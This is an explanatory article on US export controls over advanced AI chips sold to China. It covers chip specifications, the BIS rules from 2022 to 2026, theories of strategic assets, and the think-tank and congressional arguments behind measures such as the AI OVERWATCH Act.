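# How national security experts and think tanks argue that advanced AI chips are strategic assets

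## What AI chips are and how US law restricts their export

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. US companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful ones. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export such chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. A number of policy institutes and former national security officials argue that the chips are strategic assets, meaning goods whose effects on national power are too large and widespread to leave to buyers and sellers. Others argue that selling the chips to China serves the United States better. Much of this debate depends on a few chip specifications and the wording of licensing rules.

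### Training, inference and memory

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies input numbers by the weights and adds up the results, billions of times. An AI chip contains thousands of small units that carry out this multiply-and-add step at the same time.

Training sets a model's weights. Developers run the model on huge amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. This usually takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions.

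The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the amount of arithmetic the chips can do typically limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it, usually limits inference. Inference depends on bandwidth because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token.

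A rough calculation shows how far memory speed lags behind arithmetic speed. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 140 billion operations to generate one token (a multiplication and an addition per weight). At the speeds listed by the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, a single Nvidia H100 can do those operations in under a tenth of a millisecond, but it takes about 21 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes of weights from memory. So with one user, the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time, and only faster memory would speed up the answer. In practice, operators serve many users at once, so the chip can use each reading of the weights to generate tokens for several of them. This narrows the gap, often by a lot, but memory bandwidth still matters far more for inference than for training.

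### Who makes the chips

Nvidia and its smaller US rival AMD design chips but do not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The H100 (2022) and the H200 (2024) belong to Nvidia's "Hopper" generation and contain the same processing silicon. In the H100, five stacks of high-bandwidth memory surround it. The H200 has six stacks of a faster type, which makes it better at inference. The "Blackwell" generation followed Hopper.

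China's leading AI chip designer is Huawei, and its leading chip manufacturer is SMIC. US rules stop Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, and separate US and allied controls keep the best chipmaking tools out of China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this has left SMIC with an older manufacturing process, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

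### The legal machinery

The power to restrict exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defence policy law (NDAA). Under the Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods and decides which need a licence for which destinations. The Act also lets BIS change the rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, so a new rule can take effect the day it is published.

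The controls cover shipments from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many goods made abroad with US technology, which lets a US agency regulate chips made in Taiwan.

When a company applies for an export licence, BIS reviews the application with other agencies under a standard set by the rules. Under a *presumption of denial*, the agencies refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to make an exception. Under *case-by-case review*, they have no default answer and weigh each application on its facts. They can approve or refuse an application under either standard, but the standard affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it estimated in the Federal Register (2026), the government's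 official journal, that it would receive about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused.

Some controls apply to a country and others to a particular buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on the list, wherever they are, and BIS often refuses. Since 2023, the AI chip rules have also applied to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same controls as the firm itself.

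### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number that separates the chips it wants to control from ordinary processors. The October 2022 rule looked at two things together, a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* describes as an H100 with reduced networking and only slightly lower performance. A year later BIS dropped the networking test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put in its place a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

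$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers, commonly 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers allow faster but less exact arithmetic. Manufacturers' datasheets already include the factor of 2, so the result is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS) multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several number sizes, the highest result counts.

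A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the control. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840 (1,980 × 8), more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia built for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), less than half the limit.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers (TFLOPS) | 1,980 | 296 |
| Total processing performance | 15,840 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
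| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |

The 4,800 line was not the only one the H20 had to clear. To stop companies from buying many small chips that each stay under the limit, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Lower TPP limits apply to denser chips: one begins at 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and another at 1,600 for a density of at least 3.2. The H20 uses the H100's large piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its capacity disabled. That gives a density of about 2.9. So it slips under the first of these limits by 32 points of TPP and under the second by a slightly wider margin in density. It is hard to read this as anything but a chip designed to the rule. (The 1,600 line is presumably also why IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the permitted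 level, when against 4,800 the figure is 3.3.)

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's and still give it faster memory. In the 70-billion-weight example above, the H20 would read the weights in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100. It could therefore produce up to 57 tokens a second instead of 48, an advantage of about 20%, which matches what specialists reported. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimated, before mass production began, that one of Nvidia's new China chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 in language model inference. IFP's *The H20 Problem* later gave the same figure for the H20 and added that inference had become central to training and improving models.

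The H20's 20% advantage holds only when reading memory takes up most of the time. When a chip processes a long document before answering, or serves many users at once, arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H100 is much faster. The H20 is also much weaker for training.

Such comparisons can mislead because datasheets often list two speeds, a "dense" one and a "sparse" one about twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data. The rule counts the dense speed. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200's computing performance at 13 times the H20's, but it compares the H200's sparse speed with the H20's dense speed. When the same type of speed is used for both chips, the ratio is between six and seven.

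### The rules since 2022

- **October 2022:** BIS required licences to send China AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 (released in 2020) or better, and restricted chipmaking tools.
- **October 2023:** BIS adopted the TPP and density limits and, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises, extended the presumption of denial to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and to Macau.
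- **January 2025:** The "AI diffusion rule" set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for AI chips and for the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.
- **April and July 2025:** The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales, then reversed course and said it would grant licences. By December, according to IFP, it had approved only limited quantities.
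- **8 December 2025:** The Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China, subject to a 25% surcharge.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS extended the controls to large-scale remote access, required licences for five more countries and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

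The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 measure did not count memory bandwidth. The H200 is below both limits, at roughly 15,800 and 4,800. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. For each product, the total computing performance it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. The exporter must also confirm that the buyer is not military, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

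The looser standard applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments sent directly from another country still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first to qualify. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country also face a presumption of denial. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips in Malaysia.

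The US government approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House of Representatives committee released on 19 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived.

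The November 2026 rule deals with renting. In 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export at all, and in 2014 it confirmed this, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in another country. BIS has not reversed that opinion outright. It controls the chips' movement and use instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.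 (The text speaks of "super intelligence" chips, the term that an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence".)

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. That is a small cluster by current standards, since McGuire put the largest data centre of late 2025 at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same TPP per chip. Linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several sites. They also need a licence for a later change of use, such as taking on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

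The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of chips to a forbidden user after a sale that looked lawful. US-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, and to add foreign firms that take part in it to the Entity List. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue.

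## What it means to call a chip a strategic asset

Few civilian goods face export rules as strict as those on advanced AI chips. The usual justification is that the chips are "strategic", a word that governments have used for centuries without settling what it covers. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020), two political scientists then at Oxford, proposed a definition. They wrote about two years before the first US controls on AI chips, so they did not tailor it to the present dispute.

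In their account, an asset is strategic when companies and individual branches of the military, each following its own interests, will handle it badly from the nation's point of view, and when a rival nation stands to gain from that. They express this as a product:

$$\text{Strategic level} = \text{importance} \times \text{externality} \times \text{nationalization}$$

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. Nationalization here means the extent to which that cost or benefit falls on one nation and not on its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership.

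Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic, even if it is valuable or dangerous. Every infantry platoon needs machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so there is no externality for the state to correct. Basic medical research has large externalities, but they reach every country. Even nuclear weapons may score low, since governments already control them completely.

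The case for withholding chips fits this definition fairly well. Nvidia collects the revenue from a sale to China, but if the chips then improve Chinese weapons or cyber operations, the harm falls on the United States as a whole, and Nvidia has no commercial reason to consider that harm. Applying the theory to chip sales stretches it somewhat, because Ding and Dafoe mostly discuss what a country fails to build or secure for itself rather than what its companies sell to others.

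### Three logics, applied to AI chips

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which such externalities arise, and they say that chips have shown all three.

The *cumulative* logic applies to industries in which success builds on itself. In aircraft engines, for example, China's state-backed firms still trail the leaders because the research is expensive and the experience takes decades to gain. Chipmaking is similar. But this is a reason to sell to China, because the revenue helps pay for Nvidia's next design, while a ban leaves Chinese customers to Huawei, which gains both money and practice. Ding and Dafoe saw the same problem with chipmaking tools. US firms had about half of the world market, and export controls could hand sales to European and Japanese competitors. In AI chips, a US ban helps Huawei if it lacks customers, but extra customers do little for it if it lacks factory capacity.

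The *infrastructure* logic covers goods whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military, as those of railways and electricity did. Ding and Dafoe think this is the main reason AI is strategic. Advocates of export controls use it to show how much is at stake. For example, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter from a coalition of policy experts, calls compute (the total computing power available to a developer or a country) "foundational" to AI competitiveness. But the infrastructure logic is a weak argument for export controls because it is about underinvestment at home. The remedy for that is to get AI into more factories, hospitals and military units, which keeping chips from a rival does not do.

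The *dependency* logic applies when a good has few suppliers and no ready substitute, so someone can cut off the supply. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British blockade then stopped the shipments. Advocates of chip controls rely on this logic most, but while Ding and Dafoe use it to describe the danger to an importing country, the advocates use it to argue that the United States can cut off China's supply.

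People who favour selling chips also argue from dependency. They want China to stay reliant on US technology so that the leverage lasts. That aim conflicts with cutting off supply, which uses up the leverage and gives the buyer a strong reason to develop a substitute. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost the First World War much earlier if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

AI chips also differ from classic dependency goods such as oil in that they keep working for years after delivery, which weakens the threat of a cutoff. Ships and aircraft burn oil, and a country can store only so much of it, so the US embargo of 1941 badly hurt Japan, which had been getting 80% of its oil from the United States. Cutting off new chips limits how fast China's computing power grows but leaves the chips it already has running. Slower growth can still be a serious handicap while AI developers'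 demand for compute is rising quickly.

Ding and Dafoe thought that the dependency logic already received too much attention in AI policy. They also warned against defining strategic assets too broadly. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Only some types, such as grinders for ceramics, came mainly from Japan. New suppliers of standard machines were emerging in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, but the agreement held them back and made the United States more dependent on Japan than it needed to be.

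### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

A good can be strategic and still be impossible to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, lists four properties that make compute an exception:

- **Detectable:** Large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which draws a lot of electricity.
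- **Excludable:** Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can keep them from a particular user.
- **Quantifiable:** Officials can measure computing power and set limits on it.
- **Made by few suppliers:** A small number of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Together, these properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can.

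AI developers also need data and algorithms, which are much harder to restrict. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example is a 70-gigabyte file that fits on a memory card, and anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs, so regulators can't count such ideas, cap them at half of US sales or demand them back, as they could with chips. Much training data comes from the public web.

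Compute has these properties less fully than the list suggests. A crate of chips is not as easy to detect as a data centre. Customers can also rent computing power without possessing the chips, which is why BIS needed a separate rule for remote access. The H20 showed that a rule based only on arithmetic performance can miss what matters for inference. A ban on chips also does not stop anyone in China from downloading a model that a US developer has trained and published.

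### The Cold War precedent

The United States adopted its first peacetime export controls in the Export Control Act of 1949, according to a Phenomenal World review of *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige. The Act gave a forerunner of BIS authority over exports of critical goods and technical knowledge. That same year, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep such goods from the Soviet bloc. US controls alone would have achieved little, because countries such as Germany had much deeper trade ties with Eastern Europe than the United States did.

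Congressional records list the purposes of the 1949 Act as managing short supply, foreign policy and national security, largely in that order, and a dispute over edible fats and oils nearly defeated it. Security became the dominant purpose with a further act in 1951, during the Korean War. The conditions that the January 2026 rule sets for H200 sales again reflect concern about short supply.

China has not always been a target of US export controls. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved it into the most liberal licensing group, alongside Western Europe and Japan, because it saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The value of approved export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. This supports Ding and Dafoe's point that no good is strategic in itself, because whether a good is strategic depends on who the rival is.

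In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, called for tighter control of technology transfers and played down the risk that the Soviets would copy products by taking them apart. Copying hardly matters with AI chips, because China can use an H200's computing power without learning anything from its design. Controlling finished products is therefore more important than it was in Bucy's analysis.

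In the 1990s the Clinton administration replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement under which members report certain sales twice a year. No allied body now coordinates a blockade as CoCom did. The United States relies instead on persuading allies and on the foreign direct product rule.

### Arms, rockets and nuclear material

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, compares chip exports to arms sales. According to Briefly's *Bill seeking oversight of AI exports advances to House*, Mast said that even an engine or the avionics for a fighter jet must go through a government review, and that Nvidia's chief executive could sell to anyone if the chips were only for Xbox games. The comparison is right about the purpose of a review, to determine what the buyer could do with the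 goods. Mast's committee lists surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons among the chips' uses.

Manufacturers build fighter jets in small numbers for governments, while Nvidia sells AI chips by the hundred thousand, mostly to companies, and the same chip can run a shopping site or a weapons simulation. Treating chips like fighter jets would also justify a stricter policy than Mast's original bill, which called for Congress to review sales. Congress reviews arms sales one by one because most of the buyers are friendly countries. China is under a US arms embargo, so if chips were weapons, the US would not sell them to China at all.

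Another comparison is with selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. A rocket that launches satellites is similar to one that carries warheads, so a civilian buyer is little reassurance, and the same is true of chips. But the Soviets built excellent rockets of their own and reached orbit first, in 1957, so withholding American rockets would have done them little harm. China is much further behind in chipmaking than the Soviets were in rocketry, so on this point the case for controls is stronger than the analogy suggests.

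Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has likened chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) quotes the remark and notes that AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would get the chips. Like compute, nuclear material is controllable partly because it is physical, measurable and produced in large plants. But a bomb requires a minimum amount of material, whereas AI has no such threshold and each increase in chips allows more or better AI.

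Plutonium also stays usable for a very long time, while AI chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100, is already two generations old. Regulators therefore have to keep updating which chips they restrict, and controls preserve a lead only as long as US chips keep improving. Rapid ageing also limits the damage from a mistaken sale, which gives some support to those who would allow more sales.

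### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would change a chip's legal status

US law controls exports of weapons separately from exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. The State Department licenses weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. AI chips are dual-use goods, and Congress has no formal role in licensing individual sales of them.

Congress can move a product from one system to the other. Khawam cites the defence law for fiscal year 1999, which reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" after concerns about technology transfer to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act instead leaves chips with the Commerce Department but, as first proposed, adds the congressional review used for arms sales.

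The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require BIS to send any application to export AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela to one committee in each chamber at least 30 days before approving a licence. BIS would have to include the quantity, the end user and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support the country's military or intelligence services, even indirectly, that US customers will not go short, and that the sale will not reduce the US advantage in total installed computing power. Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration submits a strategy.

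The certifications may be a bigger obstacle to a sale than the vote. Every chip that reaches China narrows the gap in installed computing power, so on a strict reading of the certification requirement, no official could certify a large sale.

The bill covers more chips than the BIS limits do because it counts memory bandwidth. It therefore covers the H20, whose bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is far above the bill's threshold of 1,400. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) likewise reported that the draft would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20. The bill exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which is consistent with Mast's remark about the Xbox.

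The record of arms sales gives little reason to expect Congress to block many licences. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Congress has more influence before the formal notice, when the State Department informally shows planned sales to the committees. If a senior member objects, the department usually holds back the notice until the two sides have negotiated. That custom depends on cooperation, and Khawam doubts that it would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. The formal notice would still let Congress see each sale before it happened, whereas the approvals for 879,000 chips did not become public until months after the first was granted.

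By January 2026, the bill had gained a second tier of "restricted" chips, for which BIS must refuse every licence. Mast offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It sets the main threshold for this tier at a TPP of 21,000, the same level at which the January 2026 rule stops offering case-by-case review. This bans Blackwell-class chips and leaves the H200 open to review.

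To stop companies from designing new chips to fit just under its threshold, the ban also covers any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds the much lower 2023 limits. Oddly, this means BIS could license an H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, but would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 5,000. A new chip with the H20's specifications would face only the review, not the ban, because the second tier ignores memory bandwidth.

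The June text also leaves out the first version's fast-track voting rules, which came from arms-sales law. Without them, party leaders could more easily prevent a vote on a resolution before the deadline.

Lawmakers then put a version of the Act into the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, the Act's Senate sponsor, summarised this version in a statement in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

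| | December 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026, in Banks's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned chips | None after the initial freeze | Blackwell-class chips and many newer, weaker ones | The most advanced chips, for at least 18 months |
| Other controlled chips | Certification and 30 days' notice | Certification and 30 days' notice, or 60 in summer | Certification before licensing |
| Power to block a licence | Joint resolution, with fast-track rules | Joint resolution, without fast-track rules | None listed |

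Banks presents the Act as support for President Trump's policy. The certifications in the summary are much easier to sign than the earlier ones. The Commerce Department would certify that exports will not reduce US supply, divert factory capacity, break existing end-user rules, or give unauthorised parties remote access. Most of this repeats conditions that BIS already set for the H200 in January 2026. Banks's list does not include the clause about the US lead in installed computing power. If the 18-month ban starts when the bill becomes law, around the turn of the year, it could lapse in mid-2028, before Trump's term ends.

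## The case made by former officials and security institutes

The bills before Congress draw on an argument that researchers and former officials began developing in 2019. The first version of that argument did not oppose selling chips to China.

### From chipmaking machines to chips

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for the stages of chip production at which the United States and its allies could hold China back. He picked out photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones, so US controls would need allied support. CSET judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years.

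CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) recommended policies that would keep China dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. That dependence required selling China at least some finished chips while withholding the machines to make them. Some opponents of chip controls propose much the same today. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, also concentrated on chipmaking in its final report of March 2021 and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China.

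Evidence about the Chinese military's purchases then shifted the argument towards the chips themselves. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips in total, nearly all designed in the United States. The military also often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, sellers that US rules on military buyers did not easily cover. CSET concluded that controls aimed at particular buyers would probably not be enough.

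The October 2022 rules went further and covered all of China. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explained the reasoning that month in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces as well. In Allen's reading, the Biden administration had therefore decided that the only realistic way to prevent military use was to end all sales to China. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* supports this by pointing out that US companies had complied with the older ban on military customers, but resellers inside China got the chips to the military anyway.

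The United States was cutting off chip design software, manufacturing equipment and components so that China could not make substitutes, but it was acting largely alone, which Allen saw as a weakness. In Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, he wrote that the Cold War had shown how much export controls depend on allies.

### The argument in five steps

Since then, the argument has usually taken roughly this form:

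1. Advanced AI will decide much of a country's economic and military power.
2. Compute limits how good a country's AI is and how widely it can use it.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.
4. China cannot yet make comparable chips in comparable numbers.
5. Selling such chips to China therefore gives away a lead that China could not close by itself.

David Feith (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this case in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and on technology at the National Security Council, and is now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

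Feith illustrates AI's military value with two operations from 2025, Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders and Ukraine's drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia. He adds that AI lets a government track and coerce individuals in a way that 20th-century dictators could not. But he doesn't explain what large AI models contributed to either operation, so the two examples provide little evidence about the military value of data centres full of H200s. His remark about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, is more relevant because training such a model takes a great deal of compute.

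Feith grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but thinks compute is likely to be decisive. He cites McGuire's estimate that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. The difference in quantity is even larger. According to IFP figures that Feith quotes, US production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips, and Huawei's will equal between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1–2% of the US total.

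These numbers explain why a few hundred thousand older chips worry Feith and his allies so much. If most of the 879,000 chips approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, and four H200s match one B300, the approvals would equal about 220,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year.

But a licence only matters if China buys the chips. Feith reports that no H200s had reached China by April, and suspects that the Chinese government was partly responsible. He suggests that some officials there may want to push Chinese developers towards Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. If Beijing keeps refusing, allowing the sales gives away little but also earns little, so the refusal doesn't help Nvidia's case much either.

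Feith also answers the common objection that controls merely drive China to build its own chip industry. He argues that China would pursue self-sufficiency in chips anyway, since it came to dominate or master high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable US controls. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks sales would make China give up, but it doesn't settle whether controls speed up the effort. A government that already wants its own chip industry could still spend more on it, or find more willing customers for it, after a ban.

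His evidence that the controls work is also more mixed than he suggests. He treats Chinese smuggling as a sign that the policy "is biting", but elsewhere in the testimony he cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. Smuggling on that scale shows that Chinese firms badly want the chips, but also that they are getting them.

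Much of the testimony is about such leaks. One arose by accident when the government stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025. This apparently also suspended the restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the Biden administration had folded into that rule. Feith said that for about a year, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore seems to have been able to buy Blackwell servers that its parent could not. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Feith thought a similar gap might still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung.

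### The letters of July 2025 and June 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, organised a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales to China would resume. The twenty signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency; and Feith. Others came from think tanks, including Tim Fist of IFP, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Oren Cass of American Compass. The signatories wanted the government to block H20 sales to China again, and gave four reasons.

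They first made the technical argument that the H20 was not outdated, because it outperformed the H100 at inference, and the recent gains of AI models that reason at length before answering came from inference. The H20 outperforms the H100 only on work limited by memory speed.

They also argued that selling chips to China would leave fewer for US buyers. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which use many of the same components and packaging plants as the Blackwell chips that US companies were waiting for. They cite research projecting that US data centre demand would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, but this is weak evidence because the research was meant to show that the demand forecasts were unrealistic. Their general claim has held up better. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) found in May that chip supply still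 could not grow fast enough to meet demand, since new factories take years to build. Where the two products share a bottleneck, making more chips for China means making fewer for other buyers.

The signatories expected the PLA to use the H20 and the models it supports, regardless of who bought the chips. They also warned that the reversal would weaken export controls as a whole. Allies might doubt US resolve, and China and the two dozen other countries that needed a licence for the same chips might press for more concessions.

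In *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, MacKenzie quotes a historical argument from Cass. Cass said that US companies had handed technology to China for years in the hope of a lasting place in its market, and that China discarded them once it had its own alternatives.

The security institutes did not all agree about the H20. One signatory, Michael Brown, listed his affiliation as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Nearly three months earlier, ITIF (2025) had argued that Washington was right to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but that effectively banning the H20 "goes too far", because US chip firms need foreign revenue to pay for their next designs.

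By the following summer, the advocates were asking for much more than a ban on one chip. FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of a hawkish think tank called the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), sent the leaders of both parties in Congress a letter on 17 June 2026 with 22 signatures. Seven of the signatories had also signed the 2025 letter. Ten of the 22 worked at FDD or its affiliate, Hudson or the Foundation for American Innovation, although the letter lists affiliations for identification only. They asked Congress to add five measures to the annual defence bill:

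- **Chip exports:** stronger controls and congressional review of sales, through the AI OVERWATCH Act.
- **Remote access:** a ban on Chinese-affiliated companies renting advanced US compute, and a duty on US cloud providers to check who their customers are (the Remote Access Security Act).
- **Smuggling:** location verification for advanced chips, and mandatory reports of possible diversion (the Chip Security Act).
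- **Chipmaking tools:** allied controls as strict as US ones on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type that China can still get and that Huawei's chips depend on (the MATCH Act).
- **Distillation:** penalties for sending a US model huge numbers of queries and training a rival model on its answers (the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act).

Feith had endorsed the same five bills six days earlier, plus one to keep Chinese tools out of subsidised US chip factories, and called them interlocking. A Chinese developer that cannot import chips may rent them, smuggle them or buy Huawei's instead, and distillation lets it save on compute by copying another developer's results. The logic is sound, but it makes the policy demanding, because controls on chip sales alone would achieve much less than the five-step argument suggests.

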